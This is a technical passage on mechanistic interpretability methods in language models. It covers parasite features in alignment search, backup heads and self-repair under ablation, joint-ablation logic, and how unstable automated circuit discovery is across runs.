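The toy network can also be described as containing two real mechanisms that normally cancel. The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ contributes x to the output, and the perpendicular direction in the same two units contributes −x. On this description, the swap disturbs only one of them. The MLP in GPT-2 small could be described the same way. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. This is a good argument, but it rests on plausibility and does not rule out a cancelling pair in a particular layer.

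Makelov and colleagues are right that a successful swap does not prove that the network uses a direction in ordinary runs, but Wu and colleagues are also right that the network may use a direction that overlaps with inert dimensions. The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since Atticus Geiger, who developed distributed alignment search, is an author of both Wu and colleagues' reply and the later conference version of the paper it criticises.

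### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) look for a version of the problem that does not depend on inert dimensions. They start with a thought experiment about an English language model that matches verbs to their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Someone adds a neuron to one layer. The neuron records the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, but has no outgoing connections, so the model's output stays the same on every input.

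Suppose the same layer has a number signal that makes the verb plural when it is above 0, and its value is −0.5 for singular subjects. The experimenter uses "The woman next to the counter" as the source and "The man next to the counter" as the base, and swaps the activation along the direction halfway between the new gender neuron and the number signal. The swap raises both values by 1. The neuron goes from −1 to 0, which has no effect, and the number signal goes from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model continues with "are". Gender seems to control the verb's number, although nothing in the model reads the gender neuron.

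Sutter and colleagues call the gender neuron's direction discriminative because it separates two kinds of input. They call the number direction a steering direction because pushing the activation along it changes the output. A parasite feature is a false variable that an alignment map creates by joining a discriminative direction to a steering direction that the network uses independently. The discriminative direction may carry real information that the network uses for something else, and the steering direction may be active in ordinary text. The illusions of Makelov and colleagues are a special case in which the discriminative direction is disconnected and the steering direction is dormant.

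Their theorem gives conditions under which a linear map can make this connection. For any invertible linear map, a swap of one coordinate has the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \langle r,\, h_s - h_b\rangle\, w$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations in the base and source runs, r is the direction from which the swap reads the difference, and w is the direction along which it writes the change. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. Other linear maps allow them to differ, so a map can read gender and write number, and can also amplify the change.

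Suppose the discriminative and steering directions are at right angles, and let λ be the distance moved along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. The map works if

$$\frac{m + t}{2d} < \lambda < \frac{g}{s}$$

Here one kind of input lies above +d on the discriminative direction and the other below −d, and inputs of the same kind differ by at most s. On the steering direction, the output stays fixed once the activation is above +t or below −t. Ordinary activations lie within m of zero and at least g from either threshold. The left side ensures that a swap between kinds moves the activation past the opposite threshold, and the right side ensures that a swap within one kind does not change the output.

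With d = 1, s = 0.2, t = 1, m = 3 and g = 2, any λ between 2 and 10 works. At λ = 5, inputs of different kinds move the activation by at least 10, where 4 is enough, and inputs of the same kind move it by at most 1, which is below the limit of 2. The condition doesn't require the two directions to be connected in the network. A rotation halfway between them moves the activation by only half the difference, or about 1, which is too little here. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it applies only when the two kinds of input are much further apart.

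### Gender, carrying and other false variables

Sutter and colleagues tested the idea in real models with maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotates the whole activation and then applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and the experimenter swaps one of those two. In Pythia-1B, they trained such maps on 400 pairs of sentences to make the subject's gender control the verb's number, and tested them on 50 other pairs. English grammar does not connect a subject's gender to its verb's number. Because all the subjects were singular, the score measured how far each swap shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs.

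The maps shifted the odds strongly across the model's layers, and more than rotations alone did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the map at the best layer shifted the odds about 17-fold, compared with about 8-fold for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, however, the best rotation and the more flexible map each shifted the odds about 12-fold, so restricting researchers to rotations would not have prevented this false positive. These shifts are still smaller than for a real feature. The same kind of map shifted the odds about 74-fold for ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1B, where the subject's number does control the verb.

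No researcher would propose that gender controls verb number, so this false mechanism is harmless. Two-digit addition is more troubling because an established benchmark for interpretability methods had included the hypothesis that models store a carry-one variable, which is true when the ones digits add up to more than 9. Given "The sum of 27 and 64 is", a model should answer 91. If the experimenter swaps in the variable from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the answer should fall to 81. Rotations could not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model gets over 99% of the problems right. The slightly more flexible maps found it, with the best result at layer 20.

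But the same method also found variables that make no sense. Sutter and colleagues trained maps so that the same carry swap would change the answer by other amounts, for example from 91 to 84. For every amount from 1 to 9, the intervention succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Carrying a one should not change a sum by 7, and if that claim passes the test as readily as the sensible one, passing is little evidence for the sensible one.

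Testing on new inputs had exposed the maps for random models, but it did not expose the parasites. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the subject's topic, entertainment or food, control the model's answer. On held-out sentences with different nouns and adjectives, swaps between topics still shifted the odds about 37-fold. The results probably differ because memorised names don't help with new names, whereas a direction that separates food from entertainment also works for foods that were not in the map's training data.

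### Telling a parasite from a faithful feature

Since parasites can pass tests on new inputs, Sutter and colleagues looked at the geometry of the two coordinates that the map had stretched. They moved the activations of randomly chosen prompts to points across the plane of these coordinates and recorded how the output changed at each point. The results show where ordinary prompts lie in the plane and where the model's output changes.

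In the gender and carry-one landscapes, the two kinds of prompt were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other, at right angles to it. The original prompts all lay in an area where the output did not change. For number agreement, which is a real mechanism, singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural prompts in the region that produces plural verbs. One direction could therefore both distinguish the inputs and control the output, as a genuine variable should.

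The landscape is useful evidence, but Sutter and colleagues define parasitism by whether the two directions operate independently in the network, not by right angles. They admit that this independence is hard to define precisely. For gender and verb number, the independence comes from grammar. Carrying, however, does affect the tens digit, so the case against the carry-one variable depends more on the landscape and on the success of the nonsensical amounts.

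They also removed the two-dimensional subspace from Llama-3.1-8B at layer 20, and accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces in ten trials left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points. The drop is larger than that variation, so the subspace may make a small contribution, but the model does not depend on it for most sums. Sutter and colleagues add that later parts of a model can compensate for a missing part, so a small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the subspace is unused.

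### What a failed control establishes

A perfect score is not evidence for an explanation if false explanations get one just as easily. This happens with highly flexible maps when the test reuses the names from training. The linear maps used on the addition task have much the same problem, because all nine nonsensical amounts succeeded.

A test can pass one control and still support a mechanism that is not there. Linear maps did not align the name algorithm with a randomly initialised model, but they made gender control verb number in trained models. Such errors may even be more likely in trained models, because training creates many directions that separate inputs or steer outputs, and a map can join them. A control for parasites therefore needs a trained model and a false claim similar to the one under test, such as the nonsensical amounts for carrying.

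A failed control is also weaker evidence about the network than about the test. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, so it must handle carrying somehow. Sutter and colleagues point out that it might still have a carry-one variable, perhaps stored in a non-linear form. Their evidence counts against one proposed location for the variable, but it might be elsewhere in the network.

A failed control also cannot show that a trained network has only one mechanism. In the copying network, units a and b each carry the input bit, but a sufficiently flexible map could also produce false explanations with perfect scores. Both units would still carry the bit after those explanations were rejected. Such a map could also produce false explanations of a network with a single copying unit, so their success does not show which kind of network is being tested. Removing the units one at a time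 and then together can distinguish the two networks.

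## Removing and replacing parts of language models

When researchers remove parts of a language model, its performance often drops less than they expected. Another part may have started performing the same function, as in a degenerate model. But a behaviour can also survive because the removed part had little effect, or because other parts had been counteracting that effect and stopped when the part was removed.

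### Backup heads in the name task

Wang and colleagues came across the effect while checking their circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, the name movers, attend to the name that occurs only once and copy it to the output. Most other types of head in the circuit had several copies, so the researchers removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any other name movers. The gap between the scores for the right and wrong names fell by only 5%.

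They then searched the damaged model for heads whose output directly affected the answer, and found new ones. They picked the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Because these heads normally do different things, they are closer to what biologists call degeneracy than to redundancy, in which the backups would be spare copies.

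A sufficiency test gives no reason to include backup heads. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without them or the heads that lower the right name's score. On its own, this circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's gap, compared with 0.46 for their 26-head circuit. But when they removed a whole class of heads, such as the name movers, from both the simpler circuit and the model, the model's performance fell much less than the circuit's. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of this completeness test, in which a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original gap.

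Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal on prompts where the intact model's gap was 2.57. Removing the three name movers reduced the gap by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units so that a network learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They conjecture that ordinary training might occasionally break components and so reward robustness anyway.

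The experiment used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets all later layers recompute. In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may disrupt later layers too.

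To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time, replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts, and compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLPs, which lower the score of the preferred answer in the intact model, lowered it less once the ablated layer stopped raising it.

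Together these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score at the middle layers. This figure includes both the model's backups and the MLPs' reduced opposition, so it doesn't measure the strength of the backups alone. The mix changes with depth, and at layer 23 of 32, where the response was most predictable, almost all of it came from the MLPs.

### Single heads on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used text like the models' training data instead of one narrow task. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct next word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

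Heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so removing a head that favoured the correct word raised that word's score.

Part of the repair came from a step that nobody would call a second mechanism. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies whatever is left. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, the change in the correct word's score is

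$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the score is 20, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.4 − 0.51 = −0.11, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets most of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this as a rough guide. How often the divisor shrinks also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the words where the head mattered most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation and in every case under zero ablation.

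Another part of the compensation came from individual neurons in the last MLP layer that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds x to a word's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The neurons involved changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators for more than 16% of the words examined.

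Rushing and Nanda also found evidence of real alternatives. On more varied text, the backup name movers copy names even when nothing has been removed. They also start copying names in the name task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers usually act first and remove it. On this account, the backups are ordinary heads that come later in the network, and no part of the model exists to repair damage. The model is still degenerate for the name task, because several parts can do the job. The account doesn't cover every kind of head. The model does not seem to compensate when induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, are removed, though that observation is anecdotal.

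### Why one removal is ambiguous

*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that if removing a component changes nothing, the model may not use that component, or it may use it but have something else that compensates for the removal. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes function words from content words. Ablating the unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this small effect to training, which spread the feature over many units. It recommends ablating the feature's direction in activation space instead, which removes the feature from all the units at once.

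A null result can also arise within a single causal chain. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but without the boulder the hiker would have survived anyway. Similarly, a component may strongly affect a second component that the output depends on, yet have no overall effect on the output.

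Measuring the intact model more carefully may not distinguish a backup component from an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, in the output's sensitivity to it and in the effect of ablating it, with the two differing only after the primary component is removed.

Joint ablation can resolve much of this if the experimenter looks at all four conditions. In the table below, A is a component the researcher has already found, B is a second candidate, and the numbers are task scores.

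| Arrangement | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 1; B is unused | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A adds 1; B adds 0.7 only if A is missing | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| A adds 1; B subtracts 70% of whatever A adds | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B each add 1; the score cannot exceed 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B each add 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, A has a direct effect of 1 and removing it causes a drop of only 0.3, so both count as self-repair with the same strength. Removing B as well distinguishes them. In the second row, this causes a further drop of 0.7, because B was making up for the loss of A. In the third row, it causes no further drop, because B only subtracts from A's effect, which is already gone.

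A joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses is not enough to show that backups take over. In the third row, removing A causes a loss of 0.3 and removing B causes a gain of 0.7, so the joint loss of 0.3 exceeds the sum of the separate losses, which is −0.4. The 1.9-fold excess that Gong and colleagues report shows that the heads interact, but it does not show on its own that the backups take over.

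The fourth row is the hardest to detect, because neither single removal has any effect. As Mueller points out, a researcher looking for backups can ablate a known component and see what becomes important, but with two parallel causes there may be no known component to start from. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a test that does not require a second candidate, in which the experimenter ablates the same component in the full model and in the circuit extracted from it. If the ablation barely affects the full model but makes the circuit measurably worse, something outside the circuit may be compensating for the loss. The paper includes a toy model with built-in duplicates as a positive control. In real cases, it found preliminary signs that a decomposition made for CSS, a web styling language, had missed duplicates, but no such signs for a decomposition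 made for two Python libraries. An extracted circuit may also be fragile because it runs without the rest of the model, so after a positive result the researcher still needs to find the other component and ablate both together.

### Backups or released brakes

A component like B in the third row acts as a brake on A, opposing it in the intact model and stopping when A is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair works this way. They point out that removing a component measures the response at only one point, so it cannot distinguish a part that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

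Ahmad and colleagues therefore reduced the signal gradually. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly over half of the verdict. The team moved these neurons from their normal value towards their value on the partner statement. The setting λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint, where the core neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they indicate the opposite answer. At each step, the team measured how much later components contributed to the correct verdict.

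A component that switches on after damage should contribute a constant amount and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 components the core could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of those the slope was negative, meaning the component helps the correct answer less as the core's signal grows. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ±½, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. In the name task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation removes opposition that was already present and does not activate anything new.

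The straight line is good evidence against a switch, but a negative slope does not show that a component is only a brake. That also depends on own, the component's contribution once the core's signal is gone. If own = 0 and γ = −0.7, the component contributes −0.7 in the intact model and 0 after the signal is removed, so it only stops opposing the core. If own = 0.7 and γ is the same, it contributes 0 in the intact model and 0.7 afterwards. This second component is effectively a dormant backup, although Ahmad and colleagues would call both components counterweights.

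Some components switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it, but this doesn't settle the matter either. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, one neuron's contribution rose from −5.7 to +8.7. The doses went as far as λ = −7, where the core strongly favours the wrong answer, so a component that acts only as a brake on the core would look helpful there.

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, gives better evidence on this point. It measures how much removing a head changes the model's output, first with the name movers present and then with them gone. Once the name movers are gone, removing a backup should have a larger effect than before, while removing a pure brake should have a smaller one. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the increase in effect, a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that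 used only the intact model. The result was specific to the name movers, since the figure dropped to about 40%, slightly worse than chance, when they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. At least some of the eight backups therefore seem to do new work when the name movers are missing.

Another of their experiments is less conclusive. After removing the name movers, they froze the selected heads at their normal outputs, and the gap between the names shrank sharply. This shows that the heads' response to the removal matters. But the gap would also shrink if these heads normally reduce it and do so less after the removal, because freezing them would keep that reduction at its normal strength.

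Layers that partly cancel the output of earlier layers seem to be common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining. Scaling a layer's contribution up or down made the next layer's opposition rise or fall roughly in proportion.

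Some of the apparent repair in these families may thus occur because the next layer no longer has anything to correct. But when Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's contribution completely, the next layer sometimes pushed in the direction that the missing layer would have taken, most strongly in early layers. The loss of a correction cannot produce that push by itself. They caution that such an extreme intervention takes the model far from its normal states. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the correction pattern, so this pattern does not explain the backup heads in the name task.

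### AND and OR arrangements

Removal tests miss OR arrangements, and restoration tests miss AND arrangements, because restoring only one of two required inputs has no effect. Chen and colleagues used this difference to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. They ran both removal and restoration searches on the name task, and classed connections found only by removal as AND, only by restoration as OR, and by both as ADDER, where contributions sum.

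They then checked the classes by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND connections, removing two did little more damage than removing one. For OR connections, removing one had little effect. For ADDER connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections almost always came from heads with the same function in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while AND connections usually joined heads with different functions. This fits degeneracy well, since parts that can replace each other should have the same function.

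However, the sorting does not show how many duplicates the model has. A greedy search returned nearly equal numbers of the three types, while methods that learn which connections to keep returned far more ADDER connections. If the removal search keeps more connections than the restoration search, some ADDER connections are also misclassified as AND. When removing one input does no harm, the result does not show whether the other input was already active or took over only after the removal.

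Researchers can also mistake AND for OR when they combine removals. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Ablating two features from the same biological pathway had 0.74 times the summed effect of ablating each alone, and ablating three had 0.59 times the sum. The paper interprets this as redundancy. But if two features can replace each other, removing both should do more damage than the sum of the separate removals, because each single removal leaves the other feature in place. An AND arrangement or a single chain produces a joint effect smaller than the sum, since the first removal already does most of the damage. The ratios clearly show that the features' effects overlap, but not that one feature could replace another.

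### Mechanisms that run side by side

Backups that act only after damage don't contribute to the intact model's behaviour, so two explanations of that behaviour can both be true only if their mechanisms run at the same time. The part of the name-task circuit that detects the repeated name may contain such mechanisms.

In the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small locates the first "John" in two ways. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. The other way takes two steps. An earlier head records, at the word after the first "John", that this word follows that name, and an induction head at the second "John" then attends to that word. Both routes pass the position of the first "John" to later heads, which make the name movers attend less to it.

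The two routes are structurally different but supply the same information in the intact model. Each route has two heads, and replacing the signal from any one of the four noticeably reduced the gap between the names. Neither route fully compensates for the other, and their contributions seem to add up. An accurate description of only one route would therefore leave out part of the mechanism.

Mueller discusses another case, from work by Marks and colleagues on Pythia-70M. After a list numbered 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts 4 using two mechanisms. One promotes the next item in any sequence, and the other copies from earlier lists in the same text. When the text contains no earlier list, only the first should contribute, because the second has nothing to copy. The two mechanisms support the same prediction on some inputs but are not interchangeable in general.

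Both cases support Mueller's suspicion that parallel causes in language models more often add up than duplicate each other. If so, removing one component at a time should usually have a visible effect, provided the researcher measures a continuous score and not only whether the answer changes. Mueller also warns against assuming that the exceptions are harmless. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and removing single components would then systematically miss those kinds.

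### Several levers or several mechanisms

Yavuz's results on two-step questions, such as the Lion King one where copied activations changed the answer from Scar to Simba, look at first like strong evidence of duplicates. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Where copying the full group's activations changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too in 3 of 10 cases in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

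On the capital-city questions, zeroing 12 neurons cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, but resampling them did almost nothing. The group had passed the usual checks. Zeroing random neurons had no effect, and zeroing the chosen group cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But a neuron's activation typically had a size of 2.53 and differed from its average on the other questions by only 0.12. The same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten original questions, even when Yavuz swapped the order of the answer options.

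The neurons in the Lion King experiment had more specific effects. The full group typically moved the margin by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size on the question Yavuz had chosen it for, and by less than 0.2 times on other questions. But copying activations from an unrelated two-step question still typically cut the margin by 85–92%. Much of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the original answer rather than from the intermediate answer that the experimenter copies in.

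The separate subsets may all affect one quantity rather than being several mechanisms. Suppose three units each add 1 to a total on one prompt and −3 on another, and the model answers "yes" if the total is above zero. On the first prompt the total is 3. Ablating any one unit by setting it to zero leaves 2, so the answer stays "yes". Swapping in any one unit's value from the other prompt gives 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the answer becomes "no". Each unit can change the answer alone and none is necessary, although the model computes only one sum. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases with this property and explains that they arise because the effect of a swap depends on how much a component's activation differs between two inputs, while the effect of an ablation depends on its activation on one.

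Yavuz's data fit this objection well. On average, a subset's effect was about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Only 22 of the 2,112 pairs of neurons had a combined effect that differed from the sum of their separate effects by more than the chosen threshold, although limited numerical precision could have hidden smaller interactions. The margin also kept changing as Yavuz copied in more neurons, whereas activating a second subset should have added little if each were a complete route to "Simba" in an OR arrangement.

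The objection does not rule out several mechanisms, because two complete mechanisms can also have effects that add, as in the copying network. In that network, however, one unit keeps the original behaviour going after the other is removed, whereas Yavuz's swaps test whether a subset can push the model towards a different answer. The evidence for the separate subsets also comes only from the margin between two candidate first words. Yavuz did check the generated text for four small subsets on the Lion King question in Qwen3-1.7B, but all four shared the same two neurons. To show that two subsets are separate mechanisms for answering "Scar", an experimenter would have to remove each one separately and then both together.

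## Running circuit discovery many times

Removal experiments start from components that a researcher already suspects are involved. Researchers can also run an automatic search on one model many times and compare the circuits it returns. The circuits usually differ, sometimes so much that they share almost no connections. This may be because the model contains several mechanisms, or because the search depends on thousands of close decisions that small changes in the data can reverse.

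### How close decisions change a circuit

ACDC permanently deletes an edge if ablating it changes the model's output by less than a threshold τ. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if each edge carried its value from a corrupted prompt, then keeps the k edges with the largest estimates.

Both rules turn a continuous quantity into a yes-or-no decision. If τ is 0.001, ACDC keeps an edge with a measured effect of 0.0011 and deletes one with 0.0009, and another sample of prompts can easily reverse which one it keeps. ACDC also measures each edge with the previously deleted edges still removed, so if two edges can each carry the same signal, it keeps the one it reaches later.

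*All Circuits Lead to Rome* ran ACDC repeatedly on the name task in GPT-2 small, keeping the threshold fixed and changing only the order of the heads within each layer, which is arbitrary. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run.

Overlap between runs can be low even when every run finds the same important edges. Suppose 100 important edges are always selected and 200 borderline edges are each selected half the time. Each run returns about 200 edges, and any two runs share about 150 out of 250 distinct ones. The Jaccard index, the usual measure of overlap, is the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges, or 0.6 here.

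*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides direct evidence of such borderline edges. It compares ACDC circuits for several kinds of input and ranks their edges with a separate gradient-based method. Of the edges that ACDC kept for only one kind of input, 59–84% ranked outside the cut-off for a circuit of the same size. The edges that ACDC kept for every kind of input typically ranked in the top half of those within the cut-off.

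### Noise in the scores

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts, before any circuit search begins. They computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. For EAP's estimates of these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

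They then repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the original prompts. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. All the samples came from the same prompts, so a change of mechanism between runs is unlikely to explain the differences. The overlap was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out more than a third of the original set, which apparently disturbed the search more than new wording did.

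Changing the method's settings could produce circuits with even less in common. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed how the method combined its scores across prompts and which replacement activations it used. On the year-completion task, one version found 28 edges and another found 10. They shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086, and each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts. On the name task, two circuits shared only one edge, but each disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the prompts. Circuits that disagree with the model this often don't reproduce its behaviour, so they are not rival explanations of it.

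Méloux and colleagues interpret this instability cautiously. Repeated searches should disagree if no unique circuit exists, but they will also disagree if the samples are small or the estimates are poor. The paper's overlap measure also counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core of edges when only the minor edges around it change.

Better scoring can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG, a common refinement of EAP, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the normal one in small steps. It then multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the average gradient across those steps. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) proved in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this method can rank edges in the wrong order.

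For example, suppose an edge's activation rises by 1 in the first half of the path, where its gradient is 1, and stays constant in the second half, where its gradient is 0. The edge changes the output by 1, but its average gradient is 0.5, so EAP-IG gives it a score of 0.5. A second edge, whose activation rises steadily by 0.6 with a gradient of 1 throughout, changes the output by only 0.6 but scores 0.6, so it ranks higher.

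Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change in activation during that step, which gives both edges the right score. Across four language models and three tasks, circuits from different samples overlapped about as much as with EAP-IG, and often more. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports overlaps above 0.95 across random seeds for circuits in image classifiers, so circuit discovery is not always highly unstable.

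Some of the remaining differences may not matter for behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to find directions in activation space that reduce unwanted outputs. On two tasks in Gemma-2-2B, circuits from two samples overlapped by 0.77 and 0.58, but the resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Averaging over many parts of the circuit made the directions insensitive to which edges the search had kept.

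### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether different circuits also work differently. In its main task, a model reads five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and must predict the target. The rule is the same for all words, so the researchers could vary how common the words were in the training data without changing the task. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, with three fresh samples of each. They ran ACDC on each of these 15 datasets in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

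All 75 circuits did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size. In the four larger models, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Removing a circuit from the full model reduced its accuracy to at most 0.44%.

In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference was statistically reliable and at first made the circuits look specialised, but it was at most 0.032, much smaller than the differences between repeated runs on the same band.

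To test for specialisation directly, the researchers ran circuits from one band on prompts from the others, a test called cross-condition transfer. They defined a universal core, the edges found in all five conditions, and added the edges specific to one band. Transfer efficiency is the average gain in accuracy on the other conditions divided by the gain on the band the edges came from. In the largest model, the gain was 0.733 on the other conditions and 0.756 on the edges' own band, an efficiency of 97%. If the added edges performed a computation needed only for their own band, the efficiency would be close to zero.

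| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency | Accuracy ratio across repeated runs | Circuit accuracy recovered by the universal core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% | 0.990 | 71% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% | 0.998 | 67% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 0.999 | 53% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% | 1.004 | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% | 1.017 | 14% |

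The accuracy ratio compares a circuit's accuracy on test prompts from another sample of the same band with its accuracy on prompts from its own sample. It stayed close to 1 even in the largest model, where the circuits differed most.

The universal core did much worse in larger models. However, in every model above 70M, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuits.

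The transfer calculation seems to have added every edge outside the universal core, although the paper defines the added edges as those found in only one condition. On their own band, the added edges close the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit, to two decimal places, yet the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. If so, the transfer figures would still show that whole circuits work on other bands, but they would be weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band.

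Transfer was also uneven. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits' edges, which probably explains the difference. In a second set of 75 circuits, for subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the imbalance reversed in four of five models. Transfer efficiency was still 94–99% across the three bands that the researchers could match for word length.

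In the copying task, a circuit had a small accuracy advantage of 0.016–0.029 on its own band. The paper attributes this to resample ablation because the advantage almost vanished under zero ablation. But zero ablation reduced the larger models' performance to near zero, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was 0.05–0.07, but it varied too much to be statistically significant. Slight specialisation therefore remains possible.

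### Testing edges or whole components

These results come from edge-level evaluation, which ablates every edge the search did not select. Many circuit studies use source-level evaluation, which keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the search selected any of them. If the search selected one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, a source-level test keeps all 100.

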